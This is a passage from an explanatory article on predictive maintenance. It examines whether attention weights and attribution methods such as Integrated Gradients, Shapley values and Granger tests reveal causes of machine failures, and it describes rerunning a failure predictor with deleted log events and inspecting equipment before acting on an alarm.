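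Participants rated each factor from 0 to 100 on whether they would expect people with it to earn more, and whether they would recommend it to Tom as a way to increase his salary. Compared with the prediction alone, the explanations made participants more willing to recommend the plant, but did not significantly change whether they expected people with a plant to earn more. In the first experiment, which had 93 participants, the explanations had no significant effect on the ratings for education and job sector, probably because people already believed that these affect pay.

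The second experiment repeated the test with 271 people and gave half of them a note warning that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations described these correlations, not what causes higher salaries. With the note, recommendations in the explanation group dropped to about the level of the group that had received only the prediction.

The note worked well for something so easy to add, but participants received it again before the questions on each factor, and it nearly stated the right answer. An engineer who read a similar warning during training might not remember it during a night shift. It is also unclear how far the result applies to coloured timelines. Counterfactual explanations may encourage causal beliefs more than a heatmap does, because they use the form "if this had been different", which people also use to talk about causes. However, Tešić and Hahn expect the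 effect to be at least as large in unfamiliar domains, where people have fewer beliefs of their own. That would apply more to a new operator than to an experienced one.

### Causality defined by prediction

The word "causal" on a maintenance display may refer to prediction. In 1969 the economist Clive Granger proposed a test for time series that is still widely used. X Granger-causes Y if past values of X and Y together forecast Y better than past values of Y alone.

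By this definition, the alarm in the invented fleet Granger-causes failure, because it improves the forecast. If someone measured the wear and added it to the forecast, the alarm would no longer help, so a Granger test that accounts for wear would find no link. The result depends on which variables were recorded. A high attention weight is even weaker evidence, because nobody has to show that the forecast gets worse without the event.

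*Scalable and Efficient Large-Scale Log Analysis with LLMs* (2025) describes a support tool that applies Granger's test to groups of log messages and draws the result as a "causal graph". Support engineers use the graph to decide which log lines to investigate first. The test is well suited to that purpose, but an engineer who doesn't know Granger's definition of causality could easily take an arrow between two messages to mean that one event brought about the other.

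A July 2026 critique, *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, raises a different problem, how to score inputs that influence one another. It calls a score "flat" if it rates each reading without accounting for the other readings through which that reading may act.

Its main example can be adapted to a compressor. Suppose each extra degree yesterday means, on average, half a degree more today. One model adds a point of risk for every degree today and ignores yesterday's reading. Knowing that yesterday was a degree warmer still raises the risk we expect this model to predict by half a point, because today is probably warmer too. A second model treats today's temperature the same way but also subtracts a point for every degree yesterday, so the same knowledge lowers its expected risk by half a point (0.5 − 1 = −0.5). A score that measures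 only the size of the change gives yesterday's temperature 0.5 in both cases, although only the second model uses that reading.

The paper applied eight standard attribution methods to three small models of this kind, and each method got at least one of them wrong. The paper's proof implies that two of the eight, KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP, should give a false score to the earlier reading when the model ignores it, but in the experiment both gave the correct score of zero. They failed only on a model containing a term that made no difference for any realistic input. Three newer methods avoided false links, but two of them missed a real one and the third barely detected it.

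The proposed replacement is a table with one entry for every combination of source variable, target variable and time lag. A model that forecasts 20 sensors from 30 time steps would need 12,000 entries per forecast step, and by the paper's own account people could not read them directly. The paper has not yet shown a way to fill in the table that satisfies its own conditions.

The paper is also inconsistent about what is wrong with flat scores. The abstract attributes the problem to how methods compute the scores, "not the scalar format itself". A later section attributes it to the format, because one number cannot record which other variables an influence depends on. The objection to the format is convincing if the model forecasts all the sensors and an engineer wants to know how they affect one another. But a failure predictor usually has a single output, so the proposed table would have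 one number per sensor and time step, like an ordinary heatmap, and only the objection to the computation would remain.

The critique covers attention weights only briefly, noting that researchers still dispute whether the weights are faithful and that the weights have no formal connection to this kind of conditional dependence. In any case, the proposed table would describe what the model has learned, so even a perfect version would still connect the alarm to the failure forecast for the invented fleet.

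### Does an explanation need a causal model?

Karimi argues that the ideal explanation comes from the true structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each variable results from its direct causes and from outside influences. With these equations, an engineer could work out what would happen if somebody changed a part, and what would have happened if somebody had changed it last week. Karimi proves that the true model is both necessary and sufficient to answer six basic questions about data, models and decisions accurately and completely.

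The proof is weaker than it sounds, because Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as the one that the true causal model gives. Karimi anticipates this objection, presents the result as an ideal to approximate, and admits that finding the causal model is as hard as the original problem. Karimi still draws a useful distinction between a causal model of the network, which developers can test by changing the input, and a causal model of the machine, which no experiment on the network can confirm.

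An engineer can still use a good cue without knowing why it works. Karimi partly concedes this, writing that explanations based on correlation may be enough to detect patterns or anomalies. In the invented fleet, technicians who inspect the 2,500 devices with an alarm find 1,600 with a worn part. Replacing those parts lowers the risk of failure in these devices to 1% and prevents 464 of the 780 failures. Inspecting 2,500 devices at random would find only 250 worn parts and prevent about 73 failures. The alarm has no effect on any device, but using it to choose which ones to inspect prevents more than six times as many failures.

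The reply works only if the technicians know what to look for. The alarm identifies the right device but doesn't indicate wear, and a technician who checked only the write cache would prevent no failures. Repairs prompted by the alarm can also destroy its value as a predictor. After the repairs, 1.0% of the devices with an alarm fail, compared with 1.7% of those without. A predictor retrained on the new data would associate alarms with a lower risk of failure. If the owner then stopped the inspections, the number of failures would return to 780.

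### Looking for causes in machine logs

Some researchers try to find causes in event logs directly. *seq2cause* (Math, 2026) starts with a network trained to predict the next event. The method estimates how much an event, given everything before it, changes the probability of a later event or failure. It reports a link only if the change is larger than the network's error could explain.

Math, a co-author of the BMW study that presented attention scores as a way to understand vehicle diagnoses, included attention in the comparison, which used simulated logs with 1,000 event types and known causes. Treating attention as causal links gave an F1 score of 50%, and about 65% of the proposed links were false. A test similar to Granger's scored 69% and the new method 91%. Attention did worst of the methods whose scores the paper discusses, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the attention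 weights came from a different type of network than the other scores.

The method did much worse on real vehicles, whose logs contained 29,100 types of event and 474 types of failure. For single vehicles, 58% of the causes it proposed agreed with the experts' annotations, and it found 36% of the causes they had listed. When it combined evidence from many vehicles, these figures rose to 69% and 48%. Some of the annotations were incomplete, so a few of the proposed causes counted as errors may be correct. Agreement with experts' opinions is also weaker evidence of a cause than an experiment would be.

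More importantly, the method assumes that no hidden variable affects both the events and the failures. The invented fleet violates this assumption. An alarm there changes the probability of failure even after accounting for everything else on record, so the method would report it as a cause. Math tested the method with recorded events corrupted or deleted at random, which is different from wear that never appears in the log. According to the paper, a fault code could also look harmless only because the training fleet rarely logged it.

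Another approach uses the wording of the alarms. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LMT*, had a language model rate how much each alarm text sounded like a cause or an effect, then combined the ratings with the alarm times. They assumed that the alarms follow a Hawkes process, in which each alarm temporarily raises the rate of the alarms it triggers. With 500 simulated alarms, 16% of the proposed links were false for five groups of alarms and 33% for 16 groups. For a competing method that used only the times, the figures were 28% and 62%.

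These results come from favourable conditions, because the researchers generated the alarms with a Hawkes process. More data did not reliably help. With 1,000 alarms in five groups, the method found 80% of the true links, compared with 94% for 500 alarms. Xiao and colleagues do not explain the decline.

*Causal Structure Learning in Hawkes Processes with Complex Latent Confounder Networks (2025)* addresses the hidden-wear problem more directly by allowing for unrecorded causes. Its method was tested on 18 types of real alarms from 55 network devices, a data set on which the best published F1 scores are only about 0.6. In this analysis, the recorded alarms could not fully explain the timing of two alarm types, from which an engineer can infer that something outside the log is probably involved. The method worked best on one device at a time, and merging the logs of all 55 could distort the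 result.

Researchers can also use what engineers already know. *Prior-Driven Multi-Scale Causal Discovery in Topological Event Sequences for Anomaly Tracing* (2026) uses prior knowledge to restrict the possible links for alarms that spread between connected devices. Trilla and Mijatovic take their causal structure from experts' failure analyses and repair records instead of learning it from the data. Their prototype identified the right category of root cause in more than 80% of cases.

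Even a correct category may not help much with a repair. In the worked example, a fault in a tram's braking system, the prototype gave "part physically damaged" a probability of 0.90. The category was correct but did not identify the part. The prototype's first suggested repair was to check and replace bolts. According to the repair record, the technicians had found corroded connector pins, fitted new wiring and then changed a proximity switch.

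## How can a reading be checked before someone acts on it?

An engineer can check an alarm by rerunning the predictor on an altered record to test what the forecast depended on, or by examining the machine to see whether anything is wrong with it. The reruns use occlusion, Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, the main alternatives to attention. All three compare the actual input with altered versions of it, and they can give different results for the same forecast.

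### Occlusion

Occlusion hides one part of the input, reruns the network and records how much the forecast changes. In their engine study, Nguyen and colleagues hid three consecutive cycles of one sensor at a time by setting them to zero. In an event log, hiding a part can mean deleting an entry. This takes one run per part, so 25 runs would cover every row of the storage table.

The method gives misleading results when one input can substitute for another. If oil pressure has been low for ten days, hiding day 13 may not change the prediction because day 12 carries the same information. *TempShap* reports that removing inputs one at a time underestimates the importance of such inputs. Hiding a stretch of a smooth curve also creates a jump at each end, and the network may react to the jumps.

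### Integrated Gradients

A plain gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, so it is zero wherever the output has levelled off, even if the input pushed the output up to that level. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoided this problem by starting from a reference input, the baseline x′, and moving in a straight line to the actual input x. Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the way:

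IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The scores can be positive or negative, and they add up to F(x) − F(x′), so developers can use the sum to check the arithmetic. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 steps to get within 5% of the integral, but used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation network. Nguyen and colleagues used 24 steps and did not report the check.

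The scores explain the difference between the forecast for a machine's actual readings and the forecast for a baseline, so they depend on the baseline chosen. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero and no signal in it, such as a black image. Machine readings have no obvious equivalent. Suppose a compressor has always run at 110 °C in a fleet that averages 100 °C. Temperature can get a high score for the extra ten degrees if the baseline is the fleet average, but it gets zero if the baseline is the same compressor's readings from a healthy week. An engineer who wants to know what has changed needs the baseline from the healthy week.

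*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) says an explicit baseline has the advantage of making the question clear, but warns about average states that never occur. For example, a compressor that is always either idle or at full load never runs at its average load. *FRInGe* (2026) describes a common remedy, averaging the scores over many baselines drawn from real data. This makes the result less arbitrary, but it also makes the question less clear.

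In a time series, a baseline of zero shrinks every reading in proportion along the path, so the curve keeps its shape. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) point out in *TIMING* that the method therefore never tests what happens when the relationship between earlier and later readings breaks down. The shrunken curves may also be unlike anything in the training data. *TIMING* instead keeps random segments at their original values while the rest shrink.

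### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a forecast, the players are the parts of the input. Imagine adding the parts to an empty record one by one, in every possible order, and noting how much the forecast changes when part i arrives. The average change is its Shapley value:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

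S is each possible set of parts already present, n is the number of parts, and the factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. As with Integrated Gradients, the values add up to the difference between the full forecast and the forecast for the empty record.

Two small models show how the methods differ. Each has two warning signs, A and B, with baselines of zero. In the "either is enough" model, the risk is A + B, capped at 1, and both signs equal 1. In the "both needed" model, an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the risk is the smaller of A and B, with A = 1 and B = 3. Both models give a risk of 1.

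| Method | Either is enough: A | Either is enough: B | Both needed: A | Both needed: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Occlusion assigns no credit to either sign when one is enough, and full credit to each when both are required. In the model that requires both, Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to A because A has the smaller value all along the path from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between their answer and the Shapley answer somewhat subjective. An engineer who compares two explanation methods should therefore expect some disagreement even when both computations are correct.

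The main drawback of Shapley values is the number of model runs they require, since n parts have 2ⁿ possible subsets. The storage table's 25 rows would require about 34 million runs. Treating each of the table's 15 windows as one part would reduce this to 32,768, but the values would no longer separate reads from writes.

In *TimeSHAP*, Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) adapted the method to recurrent networks and tried it on a model that detects hijacked bank accounts. They replaced missing events with training averages and sampled 32,000 subsets instead of running every one. On full histories, which had a median of about 139 events, the standard deviation across runs was 1.71 times the mean. Merging old events with little combined influence into one part reduced the median to 14 parts and the standard deviation to 0.98 times the mean. That is still a lot of variation, so anyone who uses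 such scores should compute them several times. Merging can also hide old events that matter if some raise the forecast and others lower it by a similar amount.

TimeSHAP can score an earlier event higher than the latest one. In one account with a fraud score of 0.84, an event four steps back received 0.48 and the current transaction only 0.001. The earlier event began a sequence that fraud analysts recognize, a change of account settings followed by a login and a transaction. The scores also led to a discovery about the model when the client's age scored notably high and a later audit confirmed that older clients received more false alarms.

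Choosing replacement values is a problem for Shapley methods too. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that Shapley values based on a fixed baseline are highly sensitive to which baseline is chosen, and that a neutral baseline rarely exists. Drawing replacements at random from past data avoids a fixed baseline but can produce impossible records, such as 30 °C in winter or a Monday midnight followed by Friday noon.

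In *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025) use attention to hide inputs from the model, which avoids the need for replacement values. Setting an input's attention score to minus infinity makes its softmax weight zero, so the later layers receive nothing from it. During training they hid each group of inputs half the time, so the network learned to forecast from incomplete data. Their model for German electricity demand has 13 groups of inputs and can run all 8,192 subsets of them. One explanation took 0.6 seconds, compared with 484 seconds for a common sampling method on an ordinary Transformer. The forecast error was about 1% higher, and training took about 13 times as long.

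This is a good use of attention weights, because the method changes them and observes how the forecast responds instead of just reading the weights. But it requires a new model, so a maintenance team can't apply it to the predictor it already has. The amount of computation still doubles with every added group, and 20 sensors would mean about a million subsets. On artificial data, the importance scores were close to the correct ones for all variables except the month. But the correct scores were Shapley values, so the test favours Shapley-based methods.

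In *Unifying Prediction and Explanation in Time-Series Transformers via Shapley-based Pretraining*, Cheng, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained a Transformer to output estimated Shapley values along with its prediction. On data from a hydraulic system, the model was about 3.5 times as fast as TimeSHAP and scored almost the same for faithfulness (0.935 and 0.937). The estimates are still predictions by a network, so a developer should compare some of them with directly computed values.

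### Rerunning a 0.87 alarm

Suppose a storage device has the same record as the one that Giurgiu and Schumann gave a 0.87 probability of failure. Its last burst contains two peak backend writes with a score of 0.80, three slow writes with 0.63, and three slow reads with 0.12. The reads make a good control because they are as recent as the writes.

The engineer, or software acting for the engineer, can run these tests, restoring the full record each time:

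1. Delete the two peak backend writes and rerun the model.
2. Delete two of the slow reads instead.
3. Delete the three slow writes, then separately the three slow reads.
4. Delete both kinds of write together.

The software should keep the remaining events in their original windows, since regrouping them could alone change the forecast. Deleting events from a log is more realistic than setting a pressure to zero, because many devices have logs without those events. Here are four invented sets of results.

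| Deleted from the last burst | Writes matter | Either kind of write is enough | Any recent event matters | Burst hardly matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 2 peak backend writes | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| 2 slow reads | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 3 slow writes | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 3 slow reads | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Both kinds of write | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

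If the results match the "writes matter" column, the engineer can conclude that this forecast depended much more on the writes than on reads of the same age. That is a reason for checking the write path first, though it doesn't show that anything there is broken.

When either kind of write is enough to produce the forecast on its own, deleting one kind barely changes the forecast, but deleting both does. The engineer can still say that the alarm depended on slow writing, but should ignore the ranking of the two kinds. Someone who deleted only one kind at a time would wrongly dismiss the whole table.

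If any recent event matters, reads and writes have the same effect on the forecast despite very different scores. The model is then reacting to the burst of activity, and the table gives no reason to investigate the write path first. If the burst hardly affects the forecast, the table is misleading for this alarm, and the engineer could delete the older windows one at a time to find out what the forecast depends on.

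Deleting an event can also raise the forecast, which means the event was holding it down. The contribution scores have no sign, so only a rerun can show this. Opposite effects can cancel out when the software deletes several events together. Jang and colleagues found this in a model that predicts deaths in hospital. They ranked readings by the size of their Integrated Gradients scores, ignoring the sign, and masked the top 10% at once. Only 2.6% of predictions changed, compared with 14.5% when the ranking kept the sign. When they removed 50 readings one after another and added up the successive changes, the ranking by size did better (0.342 against 0.248).

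Deleting events from the log is less useful for checking a prediction of no failure, since the model would probably also predict no failure from a log with fewer events. Adding events and checking whether the model then predicts a failure would be more informative.

### Another seed, and the false alarms

A developer can also retrain the predictor several times on the same data with different random seeds, then repeat the deletions on each copy. If every copy raises the alarm and depends on the writes, the dependence is probably not an accident of one training run. If all the copies raise the alarm but depend on different events, the engineer can take the alarm seriously but shouldn't use the table to choose a part. If one copy gives 0.87 and another 0.35, the alarm is unreliable.

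Comparing only the weights would be a weaker test, because all copies of the storage predictor share the same age formula and could give recent events the most weight by design. The developer should therefore compare scores within a window. With as few failures as Giurgiu and Schumann had, some differences between copies would be unsurprising.

The remaining check uses alarms whose outcome is already known. At the storage predictor's precision of 0.29, about 50 of every 70 alarms are false. Suppose 16 of the 20 correct alarms had their highest score on a recent write event. If 40 of the 50 false alarms did too, 16 of the 56 alarms with this pattern were correct. That is 29%, the same as for all alarms, so the pattern should not make the engineer more confident. If only 10 of the false alarms had the pattern, 16 of the 26 alarms with it were correct (62%), compared with 4 of the 44 without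 it (9%).

The pattern would then help the engineer decide which alarms to believe, even if the weights were unfaithful, because the evidence comes from outcomes. But someone who tries enough patterns on 70 alarms will find one that works by luck, so the team should test the chosen pattern on later alarms. *TempShap* could help with this review by scoring each reading on whether it made the forecast more or less accurate. It can't be used while the alarm is live because the scores require the outcome.

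### Checking the machine

None of these reruns can show that a drive is damaged. Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2023), in a position paper also called *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, define an anomaly as a significant departure from normal, a fault as a departure beyond what is acceptable, and a failure as a permanent disruption of the system's function. The events in the storage table are anomalies, so the engineer still has to find out whether there is a fault, where it is and how severe it is.

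Inspecting the equipment is the most direct way to check a reading. For the storage device, the engineer could read the drives' own error counters and test the connections. If the inspection is quick and a failure would be costly, the engineer should do it without waiting for the model checks.

Maintenance and operating records may explain the events. In Giurgiu and Schumann's table, eight of the failing device's 15 bursts start between 22:55 and 23:12. That looks like a scheduled job, perhaps a nightly backup, though they do not comment on it. The last burst, which had the highest scores, started at 22:59. The device did fail by their definition, so the alarm would be correct even if a backup caused the burst. But an engineer who knew the schedule would ask why writes were so much slower that night than on earlier nights, which is a better question than why there was a burst.

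Physical knowledge is most useful when the engineer uses it to predict something they haven't looked at yet. For example, the engineer can test the prediction that if this drive is failing, its error count should be rising and its neighbour's should not. Knowing that slow writes mean a failing drive only makes the table more plausible.

A controlled change can separate explanations that inspection leaves open. The engineer could move the backup to 03:00 for several nights. If the ten-second writes move with it, the backup load triggers them. The engineer could then send the same load to another drive. If the ten-second writes stop, the original drive is the more likely cause, and if they continue, the fault is more likely in the shared path. The engineer should write down the expected result beforehand, change one thing at a time and keep the data safe.

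One quiet night after the change proves little, because these indicators often jump and fall back without any intervention. Switching back to the original arrangement, or comparing the device with similar ones left alone, gives better evidence. A repair is harder to evaluate because nobody can observe whether the old drive would have failed, so testing the removed drive is often the best substitute.

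### What to file with the work order

Nguyen and colleagues recommend filing three items beside a work order, in this order:

1. the model's error and official benchmark score on the published test engines
2. a deletion curve for the explanation method, which shows how far the forecast moves as more of the top-ranked cells disappear
3. the agreement between explanations from differently seeded copies, measured on a few engines kept out of training

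A plot of attention over time is only an optional attachment, and they treat their own heatmaps of the three engines closest to failure as illustrations, not evidence.

This is good advice, and following it would improve most reports on failure predictors. But all three items describe the model or the explanation method, and an average over 40 engines may not hold for the engine in the hangar. A work order should also include the deletion result for the specific alarm, with a control, and the share of recent alarms that were correct. It should have a space for the technician's findings, including "nothing wrong".

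The display itself needs a caption that states what the numbers are. For a timeline of attention on hidden states, it could read:

> Darker marks show where the network gave more weight to its running summary, which includes earlier readings. The marks do not identify a cause or a faulty part.

For the storage table:

> Each score combines the number of events, their age and their attention weights. Scores are not percentages, and they do not show whether an event raised or lowered the forecast.

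If the software has rerun the model, the caption can be more useful:

> The forecast falls from 0.87 to 0.45 without the two peak backend writes, but only to 0.85 without two slow reads from the same burst. Nobody has inspected the drive yet.

A repeated warning about correlation worked in the salary experiment, which is some reason to expect captions to help. A developer should still test the wording on operators, for example by asking them what would happen to the forecast if a marked event were missing.

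### Who should run the checks?

Most maintenance teams lack both the time and the training to retrain a network. Retraining a complex model can take hours or days, according to the EXPLAIN Project's guidebook. The developer should instead do it once per version of the model and publish how closely the copies agree. In the guidebook's process, domain experts also review the model's reasoning after training and before operators use it, which is a good time to go through the false alarms.

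The deletions take much less work. The tests on the 0.87 alarm need five reruns, which software can do automatically before the alarm reaches the screen. They require only a way to submit an edited record and receive a forecast. A buyer can demand this access in the contract. An engineer who does not work for the vendor should repeat some of the tests, because the vendor benefits from good results.

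According to the guidebook, operators at a German power plant rated feature importance the most helpful part of an anomaly display because it would guide a field operator to the location of the problem. Nguyen and colleagues consider attention weights unsuitable for that use, so operators have a practical reason to want these checks. The plant's operators also valued comparisons with normal readings and past cases linked to logbook entries, which direct attention back to the machine.

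The technicians' part is to inspect the machine and record the result, even when they find nothing. If a small team can do only one thing, it should do this. Without those records, nobody can tell which alarms were false, and the developer can't check whether the display looks different when the model is wrong.
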